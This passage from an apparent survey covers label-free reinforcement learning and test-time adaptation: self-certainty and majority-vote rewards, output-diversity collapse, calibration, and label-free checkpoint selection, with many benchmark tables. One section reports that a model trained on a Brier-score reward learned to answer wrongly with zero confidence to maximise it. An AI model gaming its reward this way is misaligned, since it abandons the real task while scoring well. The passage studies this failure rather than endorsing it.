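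Training curves in *Co-rewarding* stay stable where those of earlier methods collapse. The method scored an average of 3.3 points higher than other label-free methods across several mathematics benchmarks, and 7.5 points higher on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With Qwen3-8B-Base trained on MATH, Co-rewarding-I reached 93.7 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 89.8 per cent for majority voting and 87.3 per cent for training on correct answers. On AIME 2024, however, all three versions of the method did slightly worse than majority voting, scoring between 13.3 and 15.1 per cent against 15.8 per cent.

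Outside mathematics, Co-rewarding-I raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro to 60.0 per cent, about three points higher than training on correct answers did. Co-rewarding-II raised accuracy on IFEval to 60.7 per cent, where its lead over training on correct answers was almost eight points. Correct answers give a more accurate reward for mathematics, so these advantages probably come from other effects of the training, such as the extra wordings or the steadier updates.

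### Selective Internal Feedback

Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), Lu and colleagues' method, still uses self-certainty but compares responses differently. A response's average self-certainty can be high because the model is extremely certain about a few parts of it. In a preliminary test, Lu and colleagues rewarded only the tenth of tokens about which the model was most certain, and accuracy rose quickly and then fell sharply. When they rewarded only the least certain tenth, the model kept more of its early gain and ended at about 60 per cent accuracy.

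SIF therefore compares responses at several levels of certainty:

1. Sort the tokens of each response from most to least certain.
2. Compute the average self-certainty in ten windows of 100 tokens, spread evenly from the top of the sorted list to the bottom.
3. Count one response as beating another if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten windows.
4. Give a reward of 1 to each response that beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 to the rest.

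It ignores responses shorter than 550 tokens and skips any problem for which all the remaining responses have the same reward. A response can no longer earn the highest reward if the model is extremely certain in only a few places, but it still can if the model is certain and wrong throughout.

After one pass through MATH, SIF's final checkpoints averaged 26.2 per cent accuracy on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 39.2 per cent on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 45.3 per cent on Qwen3-1.7B. They beat Intuitor's best checkpoints by 1.3, 4.7 and 1.8 points, respectively. Intuitor had an advantage in this comparison because Lu and colleagues used labelled validation problems to choose its checkpoints but took SIF's last one. TTRL's best checkpoint, also chosen with labels, beat SIF's last one on Llama by 0.9 points.

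On both Qwen models, SIF's final checkpoints beat the best checkpoints from training on correct answers, by 3.1 and 1.5 points. SIF has no better information about correctness, so the advantage probably comes from other features of the training. The minimum length may be one reason, but it cannot account for the whole effect. In a separate test, adding only this minimum to Intuitor raised its final accuracy from 62.7 to 65.2 per cent, still below SIF's 72.7 per cent.

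Simpler changes to Intuitor did not prevent collapse. On Qwen3-1.7B, Lu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to the two responses with the highest average self-certainty and 0 to the other six. Accuracy peaked at 75.9 per cent and ended at 6.1 per cent. Randomly discarding 40 per cent of the responses delayed the decline, but accuracy still fell from 72.7 to 15.1 per cent. Lu and colleagues ran each variant only once.

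SIF slows the decline but may not stop it. Between the middle and the end of training, accuracy on the training problems fell by 4.1 points with SIF and by 43.9 with Intuitor. The runs lasted only 115 steps, whereas SRT took at least 400 steps to reach its peak on DAPO. Longer runs are needed to tell whether SIF also collapses.

Lu and colleagues also tried SIF for test-time training, running it for a fixed 80 steps without using labels to choose a checkpoint. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose by 13.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and by 6.3 points for a model of the same size that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model. The best stopping point still differed between benchmarks. Accuracy on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance exam problems, peaked at 17.3 per cent after 30 steps and had fallen to 15.5 per cent by step 80.

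## Measurements of output diversity and calibration after optimisation

A model's average accuracy can rise while it loses the ability to produce other correct answers, or while its confidence stops matching how often it is right. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly with small language models and corrupted images.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the probability that a single response is correct, averaged over problems. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k for that problem is

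1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses values of k up to 256 and treats the result as an estimate of the upper limit of a model's reasoning ability.

Sharpening can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model answers problem A correctly 60 per cent of the time and problem B 20 per cent of the time, and its most common answer to B is wrong. Sharpening moves probability towards the most common answer on both problems.

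| | Correct on A | Correct on B | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 20% | 40% | 78% | 99% |
| Partly sharpened | 90% | 2% | 46% | 54% | 64% |
| Fully sharpened | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Full sharpening adds ten points to pass@1 but halves pass@16, because the model can no longer solve B at all.

### Narrowing after training on agreement or confidence

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, measured this trade-off in Qwen3-4B-Base after training it on MATH without labels. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@16, in per cent. The last row is their method, EVOL-RL, which adds a reward for novelty.

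| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.4 / 89.6 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 34.4 / 85.6 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 75.4 / 86.9 | 12.1 / 23.2 | 36.5 / 81.4 |
| Low token entropy (EM-RL) | 76.0 / 90.6 | 12.5 / 31.3 | 36.8 / 82.6 |
| EVOL-RL | 80.0 / 93.3 | 20.7 / 47.6 | 37.2 / 88.7 |

Majority voting raised pass@1 and lowered pass@16 on all three tests. Rewarding low entropy had a smaller effect on pass@16, and the one-point fall on AIME is too small to mean much on 30 problems. Each GPQA question has four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right one 99 per cent of the time, and some of the fall in pass@16 on GPQA may reflect fewer lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing helps much less.

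Training on the 30 AIME 2024 problems themselves had a more extreme result. Pass@1 and pass@16 both ended at 16.7 per cent, so the model solved five problems every time and the other 25 never, which is close to the limit that the sharpening theorem predicts. Before training, it could solve about a third of the problems within 16 attempts. Pass@16 also fell on AIME 2025, from 30.0 to 18.5 per cent.

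*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports a similar fall for the same model on AIME 2024, from 35.5 to 14.9 per cent. Rewarding pass@k directly, with majority answers in place of correct ones, brought the figure back only to 27.0 per cent. Wrong labels limit this reward just as they limit majority voting.

Output diversity does not always narrow. When Zhou and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model with majority voting, pass@16 on AIME 2024 rose from 80.8 to 86.2 per cent. That run lasted only 30 steps, so it may have ended before any decline began.

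In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), the average number of different answers per problem fell steadily during training on majority votes. A method that uses graded rewards and masks the outcome during optimisation kept this number close to its level under training on correct answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, where almost all the majority answers were wrong. The share of responses giving the most common answer approached 100 per cent while accuracy fell to zero.

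A wrong majority is easier to overturn if some responses still contain the right answer. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of MATH500 problems with a wrong majority that had at least one correct response. This share fell from 46.6 to 34.4 per cent over 180 steps of training with majority voting.

Taking more responses per vote has had mixed results. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* found that accuracy on AMC problems was steadier with 64 responses than with 16. In tests by He and colleagues, using 16 or more responses made models collapse sooner under both majority voting and entropy rewards. A larger sample identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, which would help when that answer is right and speed up the damage when it is wrong. Self-certainty training was stable at every sample size in these tests, but accuracy hardly improved.

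### Narrowing under correctness rewards

Rewarding correct answers can also narrow a model's outputs. Researchers call a sharp fall in entropy during such training "entropy collapse". In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied it by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO with correct answers. They tested the model on five mathematics benchmarks, as well as on programming and following instructions.

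| | Entropy | Mathematics, pass@1 / pass@64 | Other tasks, pass@1 / pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 20.4 / 68.4 | 13.2 / 55.3 |
| One update per batch | 0.12 | 44.1 / 74.4 | 19.0 / 53.2 |
| Four updates per batch | 0.02 | 45.0 / 71.3 | 21.1 / 52.5 |
| Entropy kept near its starting level | 0.31 | 45.4 / 73.8 | 18.0 / 51.1 |

Pass@64 in mathematics rose even though entropy fell, so a fall in entropy does not mean that the model can solve fewer problems. Outside mathematics, pass@64 fell slightly in every run, including the one that kept entropy high. Entropy correlated closely with the variety of the model's wording, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. It did not reliably predict performance, since its correlation with pass@1 during training ranged from −0.89 for programming to 0.63 for following instructions.

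The last row also shows that accuracy can improve without a large loss of entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a related finding from experiments with random rewards, where entropy often fell but lower entropy alone was not enough to improve performance.

They also discuss an approximate formula from earlier work that helps to separate the two kinds of narrowing. For a small update, the change in entropy is roughly proportional to

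−Cov(log-probability of a response, its advantage)

Entropy therefore falls when training rewards responses that are already more probable. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right answer with probability 0.4, each in a single fixed wording. Majority voting rewards the wrong answer, so the covariance is +0.20 and entropy falls. A correctness reward favours the right answer, so the covariance is −0.20 and entropy rises. If the more common answer were right, both rewards would lower entropy. Correctness rewards can thus make a model's outputs more diverse on problems it usually gets wrong, while majority voting makes them less diverse on almost every problem. The formula omits the limits that training algorithms place on each update, and these limits can lower entropy even when rewards are random.

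Correctness rewards can still reduce pass@k if training lasts too long. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that pass@k levels off once a model has a modest chance of solving a problem. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, for instance, pass@64 is already 96 per cent. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 greatly but add at most four points to pass@64, and the extra sharpening may reduce performance on other problems.

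The drop in pass@k after training can be small. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training Qwen3-14B on correct answers raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent, a fall that would amount to one problem on a test the size of AIME.

### Rewarding novelty

EVOL-RL keeps the majority vote but gives more credit to unusual reasoning. A separate model turns each response's reasoning into a vector, so that similar solutions have similar vectors. A response's novelty is high if its vector differs both from those of its own group (majority or minority) and from its nearest neighbour among all the responses. The method rescales novelty to a value v between 0 and 1 within each group, and the reward is

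- 0.5 + 0.5v for a response with the majority answer
- −1 + 0.5v for a response with any other answer

EVOL-RL gives even the least novel majority response a higher reward than the most novel minority response. It also adds an entropy bonus and lets the probability of rare, highly rewarded responses rise faster.

EVOL-RL beat majority voting by 5.3 points on pass@1 and 11.8 points on pass@16, averaged over two model sizes, three training sets and five benchmarks. Removing novelty lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2 to 27.0 per cent after training on MATH500, and from 40.9 to 35.6 per cent after training on AIME 2024. Novelty was not always the most important part, since removing the entropy bonus instead had a larger effect after training on AIME 2024, lowering pass@16 to 31.4 per cent.

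Part of the gain may come from longer reasoning. Between steps 40 and 105 of one run, the average response grew from 593 to 1,983 tokens with EVOL-RL and shrank from 524 to 488 with majority voting. The solutions may also have become more varied. Another language model compared pairs of correct solutions to the same problem and judged that 11 per cent of pairs used different approaches before training and 22 per cent afterwards. The samples were small, with 25 pairs before training and 51 after.

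Novelty rewards do not make the majority answer correct. Like confidence rewards, they rarely give two responses the same score, so training continues to change the model even when all its responses give the same answer. When Zhou and colleagues used correct answers as the selection signal, the same additions raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 by 12.7 points and pass@1 by 8.5.

### When narrowing matters

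Losing output diversity does little harm if a question has one right answer, the model already prefers it, and the user wants only one response. A high pass@k is also of limited use to someone who cannot check the answers, because they may not be able to find the one correct response among 64. The loss matters more in programming, where tests can identify a working solution.

Losing diversity can also make later training harder. Reinforcement learning with correct answers can reinforce only solutions that the model produces, and a label-free stage may have removed rare correct ones. For open-ended tasks such as fiction, variety is part of what users want, and the mathematics benchmarks do not measure it. In classification, losing diversity can harm performance on rare or unlabelled classes, as it did in Cui and colleagues' animal recognition experiment.

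Rewarding low entropy may also discourage useful reasoning. Cheng and colleagues found that entropy was higher at words that direct an argument, such as "because" and "however", and in sentences where the model checks its work. Their method gives high-entropy tokens a bonus of at most half the size of the original advantage, so it cannot turn a penalty for a wrong answer into a reward.

### Confidence and accuracy after optimisation

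The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. *Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) used it to compare its own method with SHOT, which adapts classifiers by information maximisation. In a test of adaptation from computer-generated images to photographs, the expected calibration error was 2.97 per cent for SHOT and 0.65 per cent for the contrastive method. The largest gap in any group was 39 points for SHOT and 8 for the contrastive method, so a model with a small average error can still be badly miscalibrated at some levels of confidence.

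Calibration can worsen even as adaptation improves accuracy. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that calibration error on ImageNet-C tended to rise as adapted models became more accurate than the original. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* found that calibration error rose throughout adaptation with Tent, although the type of noise never changed. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) found that entropy minimisation raised confidence fastest on the most severe corruptions. A well-calibrated model should usually be least confident on those images because they are the hardest to classify.

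Language models show a similar pattern. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses. Training on correct answers raised both and narrowed the gap between them. Adding a reward for low entropy strengthened both effects, while adding one for high entropy weakened them. These results link entropy collapse to overconfidence, but not all of them indicate worse calibration. Accuracy also more than doubled, so some of the extra confidence was justified. Sharpening also moves all log-probabilities towards zero, which can narrow the gap even if correct responses rank as far above incorrect ones as before.

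*Less Data Approximates More* (Ma, Lee et al., 2026) proposes a criterion that depends only on how a model's confidence ranks its answers. Confidence is "faithful" if the model's most confident answers are more accurate than its answers overall, and if accuracy keeps rising as the group is narrowed to the most confident answers. This suits uses such as medicine, where a person can review the uncertain cases.

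Their training method combines self-certainty with a small set of verified solutions. On questions with a verified solution, it checks how much the model's confidence in its final answer grew during the reasoning. If confidence grew little, training relies more on imitating the verified solution. With few verified solutions, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.1 per cent accuracy on three cybersecurity tests and one general test, compared with 49.4 per cent for Intuitor. Four experts found that poorly supported reasoning was concentrated in responses where confidence grew little, but strong growth did not reliably indicate good reasoning.

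### Estimating accuracy during adaptation

These results suggest that average confidence becomes a worse estimate of accuracy once training has optimised it. Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AETTA* on classifiers during test-time adaptation, comparing temperature-corrected average confidence with their own estimator. The table gives each estimate's average error in percentage points. Models either restarted for each of 15 severe corruptions or adapted to all of them in succession.

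| Test images | Tent: confidence | Tent: AETTA | SAR: confidence | SAR: AETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, restarted | 6.3 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C, in succession | 41.1 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C, restarted | 17.3 | 6.9 | 24.6 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C, in succession | 58.3 | 5.9 | 24.1 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet-C, in succession | 19.3 | 5.7 | 21.9 | 6.7 |

Minimising entropy does not always make average confidence a poor estimate of accuracy. Tent and SAR both minimise entropy, but on CIFAR-10-C average confidence remained a fair estimate for SAR and was badly wrong for Tent in the longer test. The largest errors came when adaptation failed, because accuracy fell while confidence rose. Average confidence was also off by 17 to 25 points in several runs that did not collapse. The comparison did not include an unadapted model, so it is unclear how much of that error the distribution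 shift alone would have caused.

AETTA estimates the error rate in three steps:

1. Classify a batch with the adapted model, then classify it ten more times with dropout.
2. Compute the disagreement D, the share of the dropout predictions that differ from the model's own.
3. Divide the entropy of the average prediction by its maximum, ln K, to get a ratio r, and estimate the error rate as D/r³.

The third step corrects for models that assign most images to a few classes. For example, if D is 5 per cent, the estimated error is 6 per cent when the predictions are well spread and r is 0.95, but 78 per cent when they are concentrated in a few classes and r is 0.4. Without this correction, the estimates were often inaccurate, because a collapsed model can agree with itself almost perfectly. Comparing a model with its version from one update earlier gave even less accurate estimates, because a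 single update changes few predictions, whether they are right or wrong. The estimate was off by 81 points for Tent on the CIFAR-100-C corruptions in succession.

The correction relies on each batch containing a wide range of classes, so a batch of images from one class can look like a collapse. Small batches also cause problems, as they do for information maximisation. With 64 images and 1,000 classes, r is at most 0.60 for a model that assigns a probability of 1 to every prediction, so the correction multiplies the disagreement by at least 4.6.

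Lee and colleagues also used the estimates to decide when to restore the original model. Their rule resets the model when the last five estimates are lower than the previous five, or when estimated accuracy drops below a fixed level such as 20 per cent. The rule raised accuracy by an average of 11.7 points across six adaptation methods. Resetting whenever the corruption changed raised it by 8.7 points, and requires knowing when the change happens. The rule raised Tent's accuracy by 36.8 points and EATA's by 48.6, but lowered SAR's by 5.7 because it interrupted adaptation that was working.

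AETTA was useful here partly because none of the methods trained the model to score well on it. A model trained to lower D/r³ could do so by becoming insensitive to dropout and spreading its predictions evenly over the classes, without classifying more images correctly.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Labels make it possible to reward a model for honest confidence. Suppose a model states confidence c in an answer that has probability p of being right. A scoring rule is proper if the expected reward is highest when c = p. The Brier score, for example, gives −(1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. If p is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of −0.21, and stating 1 gives −0.30. A reward equal to c needs no labels, but it is highest at c = 1 whatever p is.

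A proper scoring rule rewards a model for stating accurate confidence in a given answer, but training can also change the answers. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that a model can therefore get the maximum reward by always answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. If a model's stated confidence equals its probability p of being correct, its expected Brier score is −p(1 − p), which is zero, the best possible value, when p is 0. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four datasets.

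Adding one point for each correct answer can prevent this, depending on the weight k of the Brier score. An honest model's expected score is then p − kp(1 − p), where p is its probability of being correct. With k = 1 this equals p², so an answer that is more likely to be correct always has a higher expected score. With k = 2 it equals p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, so the model does better to give one to any question it would probably get wrong. The table gives the model's accuracy on questions about a set of documents, some of which Tan and colleagues had removed.

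| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With k = 2, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. Some models trained on rewards of this kind answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On one set of mathematics problems, the k = 2 reward reduced accuracy almost to zero, but on an easier set it did almost no harm. On the easier set, k = 1 produced good calibration, whereas rewarding correctness alone left the model overconfident.

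All these rewards require someone to check the answers. Replacing the correct answer with the majority answer would remove that requirement, but a model would then maximise its reward by stating the probability that its answer matches the majority. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would earn the highest reward by stating a confidence of 1.

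## Tests of label-free stopping and checkpoint selection

A developer can compute a label-free statistic for every saved checkpoint and keep the checkpoint with the best score. No gradient flows from the statistic into the weights, so training does not optimise the weights to take advantage of flaws in the statistic. But selecting the best score still favours checkpoints that score better than their quality warrants.

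### Selection as a mild form of optimisation

The harm from selection depends on the number of candidates and the kind of errors the statistic makes. In the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, the statistic's errors and the real differences between checkpoints each had a standard deviation of one point. The best-scoring of 20 checkpoints then looks 2.6 points better than average but is really 1.3 points better. With 1,000 checkpoints, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. Selecting from the larger pool overstates the winner's quality more but still gives a better model.

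Rare, large errors reverse this, so that adding candidates makes the result worse. Suppose one checkpoint in 100 has collapsed to a single class and therefore has the lowest entropy. Choosing by entropy then picks a collapsed checkpoint whenever the pool contains one, which happens 18 per cent of the time with a pool of 20 and 87 per cent of the time with a pool of 200.

Selection limits the damage because the chosen model can be no worse than the worst candidate. A developer can also add the original, unadapted model to the candidates, but this helps only if the statistic ranks it above the models that adaptation damaged.

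### Stopping before a network memorises wrong labels

The theoretical stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues requires a bound on how far the proxy and the true goal can differ. The rules that researchers have tested on real networks use no such bound. They pick a turning point in the statistic, on the assumption that accuracy turns at about the same time.

Several of these rules are for training data with some wrong labels. Networks tend to fit the correct labels first and memorise the wrong ones later. Researchers can hold out part of the training data to detect when memorisation starts to lower test accuracy, but that part also contains wrong labels, and holding it out leaves less data for training.

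Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, propose a rule called Label Wave, which monitors the network's predictions on its own training images:

1. After each epoch, count the images whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch.
2. Average this count over the last few epochs.
3. Save the network whenever the average reaches a new low.
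4. Stop when the average has gone a set number of checks without a new low, and keep the last saved network.

The count measures volatility between training steps and uses no labels, although the training does. The rule assumes that fitting wrong labels disturbs the predictions for other images. After the turning point on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent label noise, the network could not consistently classify more than half of the correctly labelled training images over eight epochs. The count later fell again as the network memorised individual labels, right and wrong. The rule therefore has to stop training at the first low point, because the network may have memorised the errors by a later one.

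The table gives test accuracies for networks trained with 40 per cent label noise. For the first two columns of results, Yuan and colleagues chose the checkpoint using a held-out part of the noisy training data.

| Dataset | 5% held out | 30% held out | Label Wave | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 77.4% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 51.1% |

Label Wave has an advantage over validation partly because it can train on the images that validation would hold out. It also ranked checkpoints more accurately when both methods scored them on the same subset of images. On three large image collections with natural labelling errors, the checkpoint it chose scored 0.3 to 0.6 points below the best one.

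None of these tests involved a shift in the images. Yuan and colleagues also warn that the rule does not apply when the training labels have little or no noise, because the count may then have no early low point. The rule is therefore of little use to a developer who has clean training labels and wants to know when to stop training a model that will be deployed on shifted data.

In 2017, before Label Wave, Mahsereci and colleagues proposed a way to stop training without a validation set, but it uses the gradients of the training loss, which depend on the labels.

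### Susceptibility to noisy labels

Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, measure how readily a network learns wrong answers. They take a batch of unlabelled images and give each one a random label. After each epoch, they train a copy of the network on this batch for one step, record how far the loss falls and discard the copy. The average fall over the t epochs so far is the network's susceptibility:

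ζ(t) = (1/t) Σ (loss before the step − loss after the step)

Susceptibility is based on the assumption that a network that has memorised wrong labels will learn new ones quickly. In one example, a network trained on correct labels took 99 steps to learn the label "cat" for a picture of a deer, while a network trained with 50 per cent label noise took two. Across many networks trained on CIFAR-10 with this much noise, susceptibility correlated at 0.88 with the share of wrong training labels that the network had fitted.

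Low susceptibility alone does not identify a good network, because a network that gives the same output for every image also has it. Forouzesh and colleagues therefore combined susceptibility with accuracy on the noisy training labels. They divided their networks into four groups, splitting each measure at its average. The table gives each group's average test accuracy. Clothing-1M and Animal-10N are photograph collections with natural labelling errors.

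| Training accuracy | Susceptibility | CIFAR-10, 50% noise | Clothing-1M | Animal-10N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 76.0% | 61.8% | 96.4% |
| High | High | 70.6% | 57.9% | 92.5% |
| Low | Low | 52.5% | 51.3% | 91.2% |
| Low | High | 58.2% | 51.4% | 89.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the group with low susceptibility and low training accuracy had the worst test accuracy, so someone who chose by susceptibility alone could pick a network that had learned very little. Also selecting by training accuracy fixes this, but the method is then only partly label-free, because it needs labels, even if they don't have to be correct.

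Susceptibility can also guide the choice of a checkpoint within one run. For one ResNet, it rose sharply when the network began to fit the wrong labels, which indicated that an earlier checkpoint should be used. For an EfficientNet, it indicated the final checkpoint, as did the true measure of memorisation. As with Label Wave, the test images came from the same datasets as the training images.

### Stopping rules for outlier detection

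Label-free stopping can be tested on outlier detection, where training uses no labels. One common detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then reconstructs it. Records with a large reconstruction error count as outliers. If the training data contain outliers, the network may eventually learn to reconstruct them too, and detection then gets worse while the training loss keeps improving.

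Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *EntropyStop*, monitor how evenly the error is spread over the records. They divide each record's error by the total error to get a share uᵢ, and compute

H_L = −Σ uᵢ ln uᵢ

This entropy is calculated from the errors, not from class probabilities. If five records each have an error of 1, the entropy is 1.61. If training reduces four of the errors to 0.1 and leaves the fifth at 1, the entropy falls to 0.99 and the fifth record stands out. If further training reduces the fifth error to 0.1 as well, the entropy returns to 1.61 and the outlier no longer stands out.

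EntropyStop computes this entropy on a fixed random sample after every update. It saves the network whenever the entropy reaches a new low and has fallen smoothly enough, and it stops training after a set number of updates without another such low. It measures smoothness by dividing the net fall since the last accepted low by the total up-and-down movement. The rule relies on the network learning normal records faster than outliers.

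Huang and colleagues tested EntropyStop on 47 datasets from areas such as finance and healthcare. They measured AUC, the probability that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random normal record. EntropyStop raised an autoencoder's average AUC from 0.741 to 0.768 and cut training time to about 8 per cent of the original on average. But entropy did not track AUC on every dataset. The correlation was strongly negative on more than half of them and weak or even positive on the rest. Huang and colleagues attribute some of the failures to records that are labelled normal but get high outlier scores from the network.

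Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GradStop*, use gradients instead. After each epoch, they compute the gradient of the loss for each record in a sample. They form one group from the records with the smallest gradients, which are probably normal, and another from those with the largest, which are more likely to be outliers. For each group, they compute the cohesion of the gradients gᵢ:

C = ‖Σ gᵢ‖ / Σ ‖gᵢ‖

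Cohesion is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel out. Gradients from normal records should point in more similar directions than those from outliers. GradStop stops training when the small-gradient group's cohesion is not clearly higher than the other group's and its lead has stopped growing. It also checks the angle between the two groups' total gradients at the start. If the angle is large, it keeps the untrained network, on the assumption that training would probably make detection worse.

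On the same 47 datasets, GradStop raised the autoencoder's average AUC from 0.758 to 0.775, compared with 0.769 for EntropyStop. GradStop's gain was much larger for DeepSVDD, a detector trained to enclose the data in a small sphere. Its AUC rose from 0.502, about chance, to 0.648 with GradStop and 0.510 with EntropyStop. However, Huang and colleagues had measured an AUC of 0.637 for DeepSVDD without early stopping, so much of GradStop's gain may depend on the training settings. For two other detectors, GradStop raised AUC by at most 0.005.

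Both studies tested each detector on the same data it had trained on, so their results do not show how the detectors perform on out-of-distribution data. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding their gradient measures to the training objective. The results so far do not show whether the measures would remain informative as stopping signals if the model were trained to optimise them.

### A benchmark of one million checkpoints

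Domain adaptation provides a more direct test of selection under a shift. The network trains on labelled source images and unlabelled target images, and a validator scores its checkpoints to find one that does well on the target. Musgrave and colleagues built a benchmark from ten adaptation algorithms and 31 transfer tasks. One task went from handwritten digits (MNIST) to digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M), and the others used photographs, paintings, sketches and similar images. For each algorithm and task, they tried 100 random settings and saved 20 checkpoints per run. Repeating this with a different feature layer on 19 of the tasks brought the total to 1,000,000 checkpoints. They scored these with 35 versions of eight validators.

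An ordinary rank correlation can be misleading here because it gives every checkpoint the same importance. If a validator ranked 999 checkpoints perfectly but gave its highest score to one with zero accuracy, the correlation would be almost perfect and the developer would deploy a useless model. Musgrave and colleagues therefore weight each checkpoint by

w = max(score rank, accuracy rank)²

Both ranks are scaled so that the best is 1. A checkpoint at the top of either ranking has a weight of 1, and one halfway up both has a weight of 0.25. This weighting penalises a validator most for overrating bad checkpoints and underrating good ones.

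On a task that went from photographs to artworks, entropy had an ordinary rank correlation of 84.5 out of a perfect 100, but a weighted one of 24.7. Checkpoints with accuracies from 40 to 70 per cent had roughly the same entropy, so entropy could not help a developer choose among them. Many of the strong correlations in studies of ordinary models could hide the same weakness, because those studies rarely give extra weight to the top of the ranking.

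Accuracy on labelled source images had the highest average weighted correlation for six of the ten algorithms and on two of the four groups of tasks. The nuclear norm did best on the other two groups, where source accuracy did poorly. For three algorithms, the best validator was ClassAMI, which clusters the network's features and measures how well the clusters match the predicted classes. One of these algorithms was batch nuclear-norm maximisation (BNM), so the nuclear norm was not the best validator for the algorithm that maximises it during training.

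The table shows how much checkpoint choice can matter. DANN trains a network to produce features that do not reveal whether an image is from the source or the target. MCC discourages predictions that confuse one class with another. The second-to-last column gives the average accuracy of each algorithm's top five runs as ranked by the validator, and the last column gives the average for the top five as ranked using target labels.

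| Algorithm and validator | Task | No adaptation | Chosen by validator | Chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN, source accuracy | MNIST to MNIST-M | 57.6% | 57.6% | 92.2% |
| BNM, ClassAMI | MNIST to MNIST-M | 57.6% | 24.8% | 63.3% |
| DANN, source accuracy | Sketches to photographs | 46.8% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| MCC, ClassAMI | Sketches to photographs | 46.8% | 61.7% | 63.2% |

With DANN, source accuracy ranked the unadapted model highest, so a developer relying on it would have missed a large gain but lost almost nothing. ClassAMI worked well on one task but selected models far worse than the unadapted one on the other. Excluding the outlying digit task, even the best validator for each algorithm selected models that scored between 1.7 and 6.3 points lower on average than those chosen using target labels.

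### When entropy selects a collapsed model

In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) extended this work to 15 validators and to methods that adapt a model without source data. They used separate target images for adaptation, for computing the validators and for measuring accuracy. The strongest validators all selected better models when computed on images not used for adaptation. Developers therefore need to hold out some target images for selection even when none are labelled.

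With source data available, choosing checkpoints by entropy gave an average accuracy of 62.1 per cent over 21 shifts and six algorithms, below the unadapted model's 63.5 per cent. Choosing by source accuracy gave 65.6 per cent, and choosing by V-measure, another score that compares feature clusters with predicted classes, gave 66.3 per cent. The best available checkpoints averaged 69.9 per cent.

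They also used entropy to choose among settings for Tent, which minimises entropy on the test images. The pool included the unadapted model.

| Test images | No adaptation | Chosen by entropy | Chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corruptions) | 70.6% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Office-Home (changes of style) | 57.0% | 2.4% | 57.2% |

Office-Home has 65 classes, so 2.4 per cent is little better than guessing. The model returned to its original weights after every batch, so the failure did not require a long stream of images. It probably happened because Tent had already minimised entropy, and selecting by entropy then favoured the settings that had lowered it most. Those settings still gave good predictions on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but not on Office-Home. Including the original model in the pool did not prevent this because its entropy was higher.

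Other validators avoided this failure but failed in other ways. RankMe, which estimates how many independent directions the features use, was the best validator on average for test-time adaptation on CIFAR-10-C. But on Office-Home, it chose Tent models with 42.6 per cent accuracy, well below the unadapted model. Ericsson and colleagues conclude that the best validator depends on the algorithm and the setting, and a developer without target labels cannot easily check which one is best.

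### Consensus among candidates

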